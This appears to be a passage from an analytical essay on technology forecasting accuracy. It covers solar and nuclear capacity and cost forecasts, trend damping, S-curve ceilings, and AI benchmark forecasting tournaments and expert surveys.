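Forecasts that run to 2070 can't be judged yet, but prices have since fallen fast. *A Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2025* (2026), from PVPS, a solar research program under the IEA, reports that module prices in China fell more than 60% from their 2023 levels. Total solar capacity rose from about 1,700 GW at the end of 2023 to 3,000 GW in early 2026. Lafond and colleagues estimated from older data that costs fall 23% per doubling. At that rate, the growth in capacity would lower prices by only about a fifth.

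The comparison somewhat overstates solar progress. Manufacturers lost a cumulative total of nearly $5 billion, so part of the fall in prices came from shrinking margins, which can't continue forever. Modules are also only part of the cost of generating solar power. Still, Way and colleagues' central forecasts of solar costs do not look too optimistic so far. *Clean technology cost projections* cites recent studies that find many other projections for solar power and batteries still too pessimistic.

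Solar capacity has grown more slowly than in Way and colleagues' fastest scenario, in which solar, wind and storage keep growing at their current rates for a decade. They report that solar energy production grew by an average of 44% a year over 30 years. At that rate, output would grow 4.3-fold in four years, but total solar capacity only tripled in the four years to early 2026. As with the IEA's scenarios, missing the growth path doesn't refute the cost forecast, because under Wright's law costs should fall more slowly when production grows more slowly.

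### Nuclear capacity for the year 2000

World nuclear capacity grew from 0.007 GW in 1955 to 20 GW in 1970. In *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, Goodman and Krymm expected it to reach 92 GW by the end of 1975. They also presented International Atomic Energy Agency estimates of 3,600 GW for 2000, with a maximum of 5,300 GW. Actual capacity in 2000 was about 350 GW. *Nuclear power no longer competitive*, from edie, gives 343 GW for the late 1990s, and Bodanski (2004) gives 360 GW for the early 2000s.

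The next table compares these forecasts, and one by the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with simple extrapolations of the growth between 1970 and 1975.

| Forecast for 2000 | Capacity (GW) | Forecast divided by outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Linear extrapolation | 450 | 1.3 |
| US AEC, low to high | 2,450 to 3,950 | 7 to 11 |
| IAEA, most likely | 3,600 | 10 |
| IAEA, maximum | 5,300 | 15 |
| Exponential extrapolation | 190,000 | 540 |

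For nuclear power, linear extrapolation was easily the most accurate method, though it did very badly for solar. Exponential extrapolation at 36% a year gave absurd results, and the IAEA didn't use it. The IAEA's most likely path had growth slowing from 23% a year in the late 1970s to 10% in the 1990s, and it was still ten times too high.

Much of the error came from forecasting too much demand for electricity. Goodman and Krymm expected nuclear plants to provide close to 40% of the world's generating capacity in 2000, which implies a total of about 9,000 GW from all sources. The real total was roughly 3,400 GW, slightly less than their forecast for nuclear power alone. The overestimate of demand accounts for a factor of about 2.6, and the overestimate of nuclear power's share for a factor of about four.

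Before the oil crisis of 1973, forecasters assumed that electricity use would keep growing by 7–8% a year. Semenov, Dastidar and colleagues report in *Growth projections and development trends for nuclear power* that growth in industrialized countries then fell from about 7% to 3%. After 25 years at 3%, demand is 2.6 times lower than it would have been at 7%. In France, official forecasters had long assumed that demand would double every ten years, and in 1973 they predicted 750 terawatt-hours for 2000. Actual demand was around 430, according to Global Chance. France was among the countries most committed to nuclear power, so weak political support can't explain this part of the error.

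American forecasters did no better. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the Energy Information Administration expected the United States to have 1,200 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000, but the country had 98 GW. In the same forecast, the agency expected capacity to grow by almost 700 GW in the 1990s, but it declined slightly.

### Revisions that kept going the same way

By 1980, the IAEA had lowered its forecast for nuclear capacity in 2000 to between 1,030 and 1,650 GW, and it kept cutting its forecasts after that. Semenov and colleagues note that growth was consistently lower than forecast. Even the agency's low estimate from 1987, 503 GW for 2005, was too high. Capacity was only 370 GW at the end of 2006, according to *Nuclear power worldwide* (2007).

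In that article, the IAEA analyst Alan McDonald explains that the agency's job is "not so much to predict the future but to prepare for it". The IEA defends its solar scenarios in a similar way. This defense makes sense for the maximum estimate of 5,300 GW, which Goodman and Krymm used to find out how much uranium the world might need if nuclear programs accelerated sharply. But the agency called 3,600 GW the most likely figure, so it is fair to judge that figure as a forecast.

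Forecasters could have improved their forecasts for long periods, but not always, by correcting for the direction of their own past revisions, which went up for solar and down for nuclear. Goodman and Krymm list American forecasts of the country's nuclear capacity for 1980. These rose from 40 GW in 1962 to 151 GW in 1971, then fell to 102 GW in 1974. The actual figure was about 50 GW, and the oldest forecast, made 18 years ahead, was the closest. Someone who corrected for the steady upward revisions of the 1960s would have raised forecasts that were already too high.

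### Costs that forecasters expected to fall

Farmer and Lafond use American nuclear cost forecasts as an example of how expert opinion can go wrong. Citing a 2009 study by Cooper, they say the forecasts were too low by a factor of about three for decades. Experts may share the same information, follow one another, or have an interest in the outcome.

Nuclear and solar cost forecasts therefore needed opposite corrections. A forecaster in 2010 who believed that experts underestimate progress might have cut every cost forecast to a third. That would have lowered the average model projection for solar in 2020 from nearly four times the actual cost to 1.3 times. But it would also have lowered a typical American nuclear forecast from a third of the actual cost to a ninth.

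The economic case for nuclear power in 1975 rested on cheap fuel. Goodman and Krymm calculated that oil at its new high price cost 16 mills (thousandths of a dollar) per kilowatt-hour of electricity, while nuclear fuel would cost at most four. That would save $70 a year for each kilowatt of capacity, enough to repay the largest expected difference in construction costs within three to four years. Every extra $700 per kilowatt in construction costs would add ten years to that period. Although the fuel calculation was careful, large construction overruns could still make the forecast wrong.

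### What forecasters could have known in 1974 and 2005

Forecasters could not have told the two technologies apart by their growth in capacity alone. Way and colleagues point out that solar, wind and batteries have recently been growing about as fast as nuclear power did in the 1970s. Unlike nuclear power, however, they became consistently cheaper as they grew. By 2005, forecasters could see several decades of falling solar prices and mostly rising American nuclear costs. Extending these cost trends would have given the right direction for both technologies, but extending nuclear power's early growth in capacity would have given a wildly wrong forecast.

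Even in 2005, the evidence on solar prices was less clear than it looks now. A shortage of purified silicon was pushing prices up, so a forecaster who looked only at the previous two or three years might have thought progress had stopped. There was much less evidence on nuclear costs in 1974, because companies had finished few large reactors and the cost of a new plant reflected decisions its builders had made years earlier.

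The size of the reactors was a clearer warning. According to Goodman and Krymm's figures, the world had 98 reactors in 1970, averaging about 200 megawatts of capacity. The roughly 100 reactors they expected to open over the next five years averaged about 700 megawatts. Companies were building much larger reactors before they had much experience with the smaller ones. Semenov and colleagues later wrote that the industry had increased reactor size to reduce the cost per unit of output, but that this had also made plants more complex and harder to operate and maintain.

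Solar manufacturers get far more practice than reactor builders. The solar capacity installed in 2025 required well over a billion modules, at about 500 watts each. A mistake in one batch costs far less than a mistake in a reactor, and a factory can try an improvement within months. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* argues that small, modular technologies can spread faster than centralized ones because they involve less risk and lower barriers to investment. But it also finds their growth particularly hard to project because it depends on many local factors. Small unit size is therefore a reason to take rapid growth seriously, but it doesn't justify forecasting any particular rate.

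Long construction times make nuclear capacity easier to predict over a decade or so. Semenov and colleagues report that at the end of 1988, the world had 311 GW in operation and 85 GW under construction. The total, 396 GW, is about 13% above the actual capacity in 2000. Planning, licensing and building took so long that few reactors not yet started in 1988 could open by 2000. A similar count in 1974 would have helped with forecasts for the early 1980s, but it couldn't have settled the outlook for 2000.

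Goodman and Krymm also discussed licensing, public attitudes, safety and delays at length, and their maximum estimate assumed that all constraints specific to nuclear power would disappear within ten years. A range for 2000 could have allowed for a serious accident that slowed construction, even though no one could have predicted the dates of the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. The AEC's lowest estimate was seven times too high, so the forecasters recognized the risks but gave them far too little weight.

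Researchers have since tried to make such judgments more systematic. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Sievert and others, 2024) describes a method in which experts judge how complex a technology's components are and how much customers need to adapt them to each site. Experts can judge these traits more reliably than they can predict costs. The researchers then use the past record of similar technologies to estimate how fast costs will fall. When they applied the method to onshore wind, solar panels and power plants that concentrate sunlight, the projected cost ranges overlapped actual costs by 83–100%. The researchers already knew those three technologies' costs, so the method still needs a test on technologies whose costs nobody knows yet.

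## Damped trends and S-curves: corrections for growth that slows

Yearly solar installations grew thirteenfold between 2005 and 2010 but less than threefold over the next five years. The two main ways to allow for such a slowdown in a forecast are to damp the trend, shrinking its growth a little more with each step into the future, and to fit an S-curve, which starts almost exponentially and levels off at a ceiling. Both methods lower long-range forecasts, which exponential corrections raise.

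### How damping works

The best-known damping method comes from Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*. Everette Gardner was then in charge of inventory forecasting projects for the US Navy, where high forecasts of demand for spare parts led to excess stock. The method estimates the current level of a series, S, and its current change per period, T. The forecast for m periods ahead is

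forecast = S + (φ + φ² + … + φ^m) × T,

where φ is the damping parameter. If φ is 0.9, the forecast rises by 90% of T in the first period, 81% in the second and 73% in the third.

Suppose sales of a product rose from 100 to 110 units in the past year. If we take these figures at face value, S is 110 and T is 10. The table shows the forecasts for five values of φ.

| φ | Trend | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
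|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 0.5 | Strongly damped | 115 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.9 | Damped | 119 | 147 | 169 | 189 |
| 1 | Linear | 120 | 160 | 210 | 310 |
| 1.1 | Exponential | 121 | 177 | 285 | 740 |

With a φ of 0.9, the forecast never exceeds 200, while a φ of 1.1 gives exactly the same result as exponential extrapolation at 10% a year. Gardner and McKenzie allowed only values from 0 to 1, because they thought a φ above 1 was probably dangerous in an automatic system.

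Technology forecasters usually work with percentages, and they can damp those instead. *Exponential smoothing with a damped multiplicative trend* (2003) covers such trends, which some researchers think are more common in real data than linear ones. If we damp the 10% growth in the sales example with a φ of 0.9, it becomes 9% in the first year and 8% in the second. The forecast is then 192 after ten years and 234 after 20, both below the linear forecast, so even fairly mild damping can cancel the whole effect of an exponential correction.

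### Damped trends in the M competitions

The M competitions, led by the researcher Spyros Makridakis, compare forecasting methods on large collections of real data. The organizers hold back the end of each series and check how well each method predicts it. In the first competition, which used 1,001 series, methods with a linear trend typically overshot at long lead times.

Gardner and McKenzie tested their method on the same data. For each series, they chose the φ that gave the best one-step-ahead forecasts of past data. The next table shows the average absolute percentage errors. A step is a year, a quarter or a month, depending on the series.

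| Steps ahead | Mean error, linear | Mean error, damped | Median error, linear | Median error, damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7% | 8.3% | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| 6 | 19.7% | 17.9% | 9.1% | 9.3% |
| 12 | 19.9% | 16.7% | 10.2% | 9.3% |
| 18 | 24.8% | 21.7% | 13.0% | 11.9% |
| All | 18.1% | 16.2% | 8.8% | 8.4% |

Damping reduced the mean error more than the median error, so much of its benefit probably came from preventing a few very large errors. Percentage errors also favor low forecasts, as Tofallis pointed out, so they exaggerate the benefit somewhat. Choosing better starting values mattered more than damping. The competition's own version of the linear method had a mean error of 22.9%, and Gardner and McKenzie reduced this to 18.1% by changing only the starting values.

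Their comparison didn't include exponential trends. But a linear trend was already too steep for many of these series, and an exponential trend that starts with the same growth is steeper still.

Damping every series was a mistake, however. A commercial system by Lewandowski did so and had one of the best median errors in the competition but a poor mean error. Its long-range forecasts fell well below the data when a series had a strong trend.

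The third competition, M3, used 3,003 series, and damping again improved on a linear trend. When Gardner and McKenzie later fitted their method to these series, it damped the trend in 84% of them, and in about half of those cases almost no trend was left. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, knew of only one study in which another method had beaten the damped trend. That study was M3 itself, where the winning method, Theta, was more accurate. Theta also reduces the trend, because it is equivalent to fitting a straight line and using half its slope.

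### The advice to be conservative

J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher (not the Armstrong who graded Kurzweil's predictions), was already recommending less weight on uncertain trends in 1978. Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting*, extend this to a general rule, "be conservative", with a checklist of 28 guidelines. Four of the guidelines tell forecasters to modify a trend, usually by damping it:

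- The series is variable or unstable. Eight papers found that following this guideline reduces errors, by 12% on average.
- The trend conflicts with the forces known to affect the series. One paper found a 31% reduction.
- The forecast reaches further ahead than the data go back. One paper found a 43% reduction.
- The short-term and long-term trends point in different directions. Armstrong and colleagues found no studies that tested this.

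*Golden Rule of forecasting rearticulated* (2015), a reply to critics, says that a single violation of the rule is likely to increase error by 44%. That figure is an average over all the guidelines with evidence, many of which are unrelated to trends. Following the first guideline on the list, the only one of the four with much evidence, reduces error by 12%, so ignoring it increases error by about 14%.

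Armstrong and colleagues call a forecast conservative if it fits cumulative knowledge about the present and the past. They at first equated conservatism with predicting less change, but they dropped that definition because a large change is sometimes more consistent with what people know, as when a poor country has just removed major barriers to trade and investment. By their current definition, a forecaster in 2010 who expected solar costs to keep falling by 10% a year was more conservative than the modelers who expected 2.6%.

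This makes the rule more sensible but harder to apply, because people disagree about what the cumulative knowledge is. Armstrong and colleagues dismiss the warming forecasts of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for ignoring research on forecasting methods, but most climate scientists would reply that those forecasts draw on a great deal of knowledge about the climate.

Gardner supports the rule in general but objects to three of the four trend guidelines. The second requires forecasters to notice in real time that the forces behind a trend have changed. He thinks the third is too cautious. In his own work forecasting how many frequent flyer miles airline customers will redeem, there may be little relevant history after a merger or policy change, but strong reasons to expect growth. The fourth can go wrong because every lasting change of direction looks like a short-term trend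 at first. Fildes and Petropoulos (2014), in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, also warn against applying the rule automatically.

Past technology forecasts provide some evidence for caution. Gardner cites a 1989 book by Steven Schnaars, who reviewed 30 years of published forecasts for new technologies, products and markets. Most were too high, and those that assumed accelerating growth had the largest errors. But published forecasts of new products may be unusually optimistic, so these errors don't show that extending a long record of measured progress will also produce forecasts that are too high.

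### Is it a mistake to expect less growth?

People also damp trends when they forecast by eye. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, tested three explanations. People might start from the latest value and adjust too little, be influenced by the other trends in the experiment, or have learned from experience that steep trends rarely last.

In the first experiment, 662 people saw graphs of a company's past sales and predicted the next eight figures. Their forecasts were too low for the steeper curves, as expected, but too high for the flattest ones. Too little adjustment can't explain this, because it would make every forecast of a rising series too low. People also gave higher forecasts for the same curve if they had seen steeper ones. But in the third experiment, 965 people saw only one graph each, and their forecasts were still too low for steeper curves and too high for flattening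 ones, although the overshoot was weaker.

Harvey and Reimers conclude that people have a sense of how fast things usually grow and pull their forecasts toward it. They do this more when the data are noisy, which is reasonable. A 1983 study by Keren suggests that this sense depends on experience. When Keren asked people in Canada and Israel to forecast exponentially rising food prices, the Israelis, who had lived with higher inflation, underestimated the prices much less.

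Harvey and Reimers see this habit of damping trends as a sensible adaptation, because real-world growth often slows and damping improves statistical forecasts. This argument is strongest for quantities that grow at familiar rates. Someone whose sense of growth comes from prices and sales will expect far too little growth from a technology that doubles every two years. It is also unclear how well the results apply to exponential growth, because even the steepest curves in these experiments grew more slowly than an exponential eventually does.

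The answers in the early laboratory experiments were probably too low for this defense. Wagenaar's subjects had a typical β of 0.20 for series of numbers, so they treated five years of growth as if it were one year's. Damping percentage growth would give the same forecast only if φ were about 0.51. Gardner's rule of thumb is that when φ is below about 0.50, a forecaster might as well ignore the trend. Such strong damping makes sense for erratic data, but these series were perfectly smooth, and the experimenters had told people that nothing would interrupt the growth. By contrast, someone who forecasts a noisy sales series below its trend may need no correction.

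### Do business series resemble technology data?

Most series in the first M competition were very different from the technology data in this debate. Of the 1,001 series, 617 were monthly and only 181 were yearly. More than half recorded company or industry sales, and most of the rest were macroeconomic. The forecasts reached 18 months ahead for monthly series and six years ahead for yearly ones, while Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts reached up to 20 years ahead.

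The yearly series are the closest match, and damping did little for them. Gardner and McKenzie examined a sample of 111 series, 20 of them yearly. Most of the yearly series had a strong trend, so the method damped only about 20% of them and was about as accurate on average as a linear trend. It damped more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly series, whose trends were far more erratic, and improved accuracy there. Twenty series are too few to settle the matter, but they give no reason to damp a steady yearly trend.

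Technology costs also give little reason to damp trends. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, so damping them would have made the average forecast too pessimistic about progress. Mild damping might have helped at longer lead times, or for technologies left out of the sample because they had not improved.

For solar installations, damping would have improved only one of the four five-year forecasts discussed earlier. Halving the growth in logarithms turns a fourfold increase over the last five years into a forecast of a twofold increase over the next five. This would have lowered the 2015 forecast from 231 GW to 65 GW, much closer to the actual 50 GW. But the other three forecasts were already too low or almost exactly right, and damping would have made them worse. The average absolute log error would have risen from 0.79 to 0.90, and the average signed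 log error would have gone from about zero to −0.78.

### Why early data can't fix the ceiling

Damping slows growth according to how far ahead the forecast looks. An S-curve slows it according to how close the quantity is to its ceiling. The standard S-curve, the logistic, is

Y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the date when the quantity reaches half its ceiling. The growth rate at any moment is

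k × (1 − Y/L).

At 5% of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 95% of its initial value. A forecaster then has to infer the ceiling from a 5% slowdown, which ordinary noise in the data can easily hide.

The table shows four technologies that differ only in their ceilings. Each stands at 1 today and has a k of 0.3, or initial growth of about 35% a year.

| Ceiling | 10 years ago | 5 years ago | Today | In 10 years | In 20 years |
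|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.052 | 0.232 | 1 | 10.3 | 19 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.225 | 1 | 16.9 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.223 | 1 | 19.7 | 288 |
| None (exponential) | 0.050 | 0.223 | 1 | 20.1 | 403 |

Their histories differ by at most about 5% over the past ten years, but in 20 years the largest value is 21 times the smallest. Small changes in k could make the histories match more closely. More precise measurement might help, but not if growth varies from year to year by more than these differences.

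### A false ceiling for wind and solar power

In 2017, Hansen and colleagues fitted logistic curves to the world's wind and solar capacity from 1997 to 2015. They concluded that growth was already slowing and would stop at not much more than twice the existing capacity, which would be too little for wind and solar power to replace most fossil fuels.

Rypdal, in *Can Limits to Growth in the Renewable Energy Sector be Inferred*, found that the data could not support this conclusion. One problem was fitting the curve to raw capacity, which gives the last few years most of the influence. Adding a single year of solar data changed the logistic curve dramatically when Rypdal fitted it this way, but made almost no difference when he fitted the logarithm of capacity instead.

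The logistic curve fit the past slightly better than an exponential, but this is weak evidence. An exponential is a logistic curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so a logistic curve whose ceiling can be freely chosen will always fit at least as well. The apparent decline in the growth rate was also less significant than it seemed, because good and bad years came in runs. The 19 yearly figures may contain only about as much information as four independent ones.

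Rypdal then simulated 100 random histories from each model. The two sets overlapped throughout the period with data and began to separate about five years after it ended. After allowing for uncertainty in the fitted curves, he estimated that choosing between the models would take at least another decade of data. There was also a fair chance that the ceiling was more than ten times the existing capacity.

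The world has since passed the proposed ceiling. Wind and solar capacity totalled roughly 650 GW in 2015, so a ceiling of twice that would be 1,300 GW. By 2024 capacity had reached almost 3,000 GW, according to figures in Wagenvoort's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026). Exponential extrapolation at the average growth rate from 1997 to 2015 would also have been inaccurate, giving nearly 6,000 GW, about twice the real figure. The two errors were proportionally similar by 2024, but the error from a false ceiling increases every year that growth continues.

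### Standard fits that put the ceiling too low

Wagenvoort shows that errors like this come from more than bad luck. He simulated technologies that follow a logistic curve plus random noise, and fitted a logistic curve to the early part of each history. This tests the method under ideal conditions, because the forecaster already knows the right kind of curve and has to estimate only its parameters.

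When the simulated technologies had reached 5% of their true ceiling, the median fitted ceiling was about 0.4 times the true one, and half of the estimates were between 0.2 and 0.55 times the true value. The fitted halfway date was about three years too early. These biases persisted until the data covered 30–40% of the curve, but the estimated growth rate was about right at every stage.

In the example above, the technology with a ceiling of 20 is now at 5% of that level. A typical fit would put the ceiling at about 8, so the forecast for 20 years from now would be less than half the true value of 19. A forecaster who chose an S-curve to avoid the overestimate from exponential extrapolation would end up with an underestimate instead.

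Fitting raw values instead of transformed ones made the results far less reliable. The median estimate at 5% was somewhat better, at about 0.7 times the true ceiling, but half of the estimates fell between 0.2 and 20 times the true ceiling. A few enormous estimates can then make the average forecast far too high even though the median forecast is too low.

Wagenvoort proposes a correction based on a technique called the bootstrap, in which a forecaster creates artificial data that resemble the real data. It has four steps:

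1. Fit a logistic curve to the real data.
2. Use the fitted growth rate and noise to simulate many artificial technologies with a known ceiling.
3. Fit curves to the artificial data and measure how far the fitted ceilings fall short at the same stage of growth.
4. Divide the original estimate by that ratio, then fit the other parameters again.

If the fitted ceilings in step 3 average 0.4 times the true one, an original estimate of 8 becomes 20. In the simulations, the correction brought the median estimate close to the true ceiling even at 5% of the curve, and half of the estimates were between 0.6 and 1.25 times the true ceiling. But the forecaster has to know what kind of noise affects the data, and the method works less well when the data are very noisy.

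This makes solar power a hard case, because the noise in its data is about five times as large as in the main simulations. The corrected curve predicts over 9,000 GW of solar capacity by 2030. To reach that, the world would need to add around 1,200 GW a year, nearly twice the record set in 2025 and far more than SolarPower Europe expects even for 2030. The correction for low ceilings has therefore probably raised the solar forecast too far.

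### What 120 completed growth paths show

Forecasters can also learn about ceilings from technologies that have reached or neared them. Wagenvoort and his coauthors collected 1,362 series and selected 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones, that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceilings. After adjusting for differences in size, speed and timing, they found that a single curve explained 93% of the variation.

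It isn't the logistic curve. In their preferred version, the growth rate is

k × (1 − (Y/L)^(2/3)),

which falls sooner. At 10% of the ceiling, growth has already slowed by 22%, compared with 10% for the logistic. At half the ceiling, it has slowed by 63% instead of 50%. A forecaster who sees growth slow by a fifth and assumes a logistic curve would conclude that the technology is at 20% of its ceiling, when it may be at only 9%.

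The researchers tested the curve by forecasting each technology from its early data, combined with estimates of typical growth rates and noise from the whole collection. Forecasts made when a technology had reached 5% of its ceiling were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even several decades ahead. That is impressive, but the test was not entirely fair because the researchers had used the complete histories to choose the shape of the curve. The forecast ranges were also somewhat too narrow at the top, and the researchers widened them afterward.

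For solar power, the 90% range for the present position is 0.3% to 14% of the ceiling. The thesis puts solar output in 2050 at 13 to 470 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, with a median of about 80, a wider range than in the group's separate paper. Such forecasts allow for a slowdown without fixing its date, which is much safer than fitting one curve and trusting its ceiling.

The researchers included only technologies that grew large and then leveled off, so the collection omits products that failed early and technologies that are still far from their ceilings. This selection could also explain why the newer technologies in the collection spread faster than the older ones, a pattern that seems to support Kurzweil's view that progress accelerates. A recent technology that spreads slowly would be left out because it hasn't had time to reach 80% of its ceiling.

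### When one S-curve follows another

Kurzweil argues that a successor takes over whenever a technology levels off. If he is right, a forecaster who fits an S-curve to the current technology may predict its ceiling correctly but still badly underestimate what people will be able to do.

A series of S-curves doesn't always add up to exponential growth. If a new technology arrives every ten years with a ceiling ten times as high as the last, the overall trend grows by about 26% a year. If the successors arrive every 15 years instead, growth falls to about 17%. If each new technology adds only as much as the previous one did, the total grows roughly linearly. Steady exponential growth therefore requires successors that arrive at regular intervals and improve by a constant factor, and a past trend can't guarantee either.

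The best evidence for extrapolating a trend past the limits of the current design is that some trends, such as the one in computing for over a century, have survived many changes in the underlying technology. Farmer and Lafond's cost series cover categories of product, such as memory chips, whose manufacturers changed designs and methods many times. Past rates of improvement still gave unbiased forecasts for about a decade ahead. An engineer who considered only the limits of the current design would often have predicted a slowdown too early.

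However, it is easy to find successful chains of technologies in hindsight and forget the ones that broke. Airliners became much faster when jets replaced propellers, and Concorde seemed to be the next step. It entered service in 1976 and retired in 2003 without a successor, and airliners today fly no faster than in the 1960s. Supersonic flight was too expensive and noisy to replace ordinary jets.

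A similar chain can form when a technology spreads from one region to another. Rypdal found that wind capacity in Europe was growing more slowly than an exponential, though without any sign of a ceiling, while global wind and solar capacity still looked exponential. He suggests that expansion into new regions was speeding up global growth. This effect will end when no new regions remain. As solar installations decline in China, the largest market, other countries would have to expand theirs enormously to maintain the old growth rate.

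Forecasters can judge some of these chains in advance. If a successor is already on sale and getting cheaper, they have good reason to expect the trend to continue. A successor that exists only in a laboratory may arrive years late. If there is no specific candidate, the past trend is still some evidence that one will appear, but the forecast range should include a long plateau.

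## AI forecasting tournaments and expert surveys

Since 2016, researchers have repeatedly asked AI specialists, skilled forecasters and the public how quickly AI will improve. Most of the forecasts we can now check were too low. Exponential growth bias, the error that an exponential correction is meant to fix, may explain some of this, but someone who compounds correctly will still guess too low if the starting figure is out of date or the trend speeds up.

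Many of the forecasts are about benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for testing AI systems. The score is usually the percentage that the best system gets right.

### Scores that can't pass 100%

A score of 40% can double to 80% but can't double again, so percentage scores are more likely to follow an S-curve with a ceiling at 100% than to keep growing exponentially.

Just as a logarithmic scale turns exponential growth into a straight line, log-odds do the same for a logistic S-curve. The odds are the share of questions a system gets right divided by the share it gets wrong, so for a score p,

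log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

On a logistic curve that levels off at 100%, the log-odds rise by the same amount every year. When the score p is very low, the curve is almost exponential, because p / (1 − p) is close to p.

| Rise in score | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 80% to 90% | 10 | 0.81 |

In log-odds, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as large as one from 10% to 12%. If a benchmark score rose from 2% to 4% last year, an equal step would take a score of 10% to about 18%.

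Log-odds have limits too. They rise steadily only if the difficulty of the questions is suitably spread, and a benchmark with faulty questions has a real ceiling below 100%.

### Test scores forecast in 2021 and 2022

In mid-2021, machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters, people selected for an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, predicted the best scores AI models would reach by June 2022 on two tests. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects. The best MATH score at the time of the contest was 6.9%. The median forecast was 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%. For MMLU, they predicted 57.1% and the actual score was 67.5%.

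The forecasters badly underestimated how fast MATH scores would rise, but exponential growth bias doesn't explain the error. They expected a score of 52% by 2025, which means growth of 66% a year. In log-odds, their forecasts for 2022 and 2025 lie almost exactly on a straight line from the starting score, which is a sensible curve. But the first year's rise in log-odds was about four times as large as they expected.

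Forecasters were again too low in Steinhardt's follow-up contest for 2023, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports.

Forecasters in the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament, held on a public forecasting website, also underestimated progress on benchmarks. But they overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and to a lesser extent in economic measures. A rule that raised all their forecasts would have made many of them worse.

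The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had a similar result. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 questions with known answers. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to four AI outcomes that occurred.

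| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four outcomes depended on better language models, so they are weaker evidence of bias than four unrelated surprises would be. Still, superforecasters gave them an average probability of only 9.7%.

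Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, by a factor of 32, and experts overestimated it by a factor of 60.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the rule either. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit simple rules, so the result is only modest support for extrapolating trends in AI.

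### When the predicted date keeps moving

In other surveys, experts predict dates instead of scores. In 2016, the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI scientists when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded their median forecasts and found six too early and six too late. Only one milestone fell outside the scientists' 90% range.

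Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with mostly different scientists, and their predictions were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than predicted and none came later. Eight of the nine fell outside the 90% range.

The scientists may have been expressing how hard each task sounded rather than predicting a date. If people always say that a moderately hard task is six years away, and the task is achieved in 2023, their forecast from 2016 will look accurate but the same forecast from 2022 will be five years too late. Alexander found that the typical predicted date moved three years later between the surveys. It would not have moved if respondents had kept to a fixed date, and would have moved about six years if they had kept to a fixed distance from the present.

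Some respondents also seem not to have known what AI could already do. A program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but in 2022 the median forecast for that milestone was 2027. By the judges' count, ChatGPT reached five more milestones three months after the survey, when the median forecasts had been four to ten years.

Moving every date earlier would have reduced the average error of the 2022 forecasts. It wouldn't have improved the predicted order of the milestones, which correlated only weakly with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2). In 2016, when early and late arrivals balanced out, the same correction would have biased the forecasts.

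The wording of a question can change a forecast more than any correction for exponential growth. In Grace's 2016 survey, the median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. The median date for automating every occupation, which should mean nearly the same thing, was 2138.

### The AI 2025 survey

Forecasts for the end of 2025 were much better. Around the start of that year, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analyzed the results with the organizers. The table shows the median forecasts for four benchmarks scored as percentages. The starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3 model, which was announced while the survey was open.

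| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +0.55 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −0.57 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −1.03 |

The OSWorld error is almost twice as large as the SWE-bench error in percentage points, but about the same size in log-odds, because each percentage point changes the log-odds more near 100%. A fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, covers machine learning research tasks and isn't scored as a percentage. Its median forecast was 1.1, and the outcome was 1.13.

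Some forecasters who guessed too high on SWE-bench had argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. They usually do, but a score above 70% is already past the steepest part. Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it tested, so 88% was a lot to expect of any single model. On RE-Bench, a few forecasters predicted scores above the theoretical maximum.

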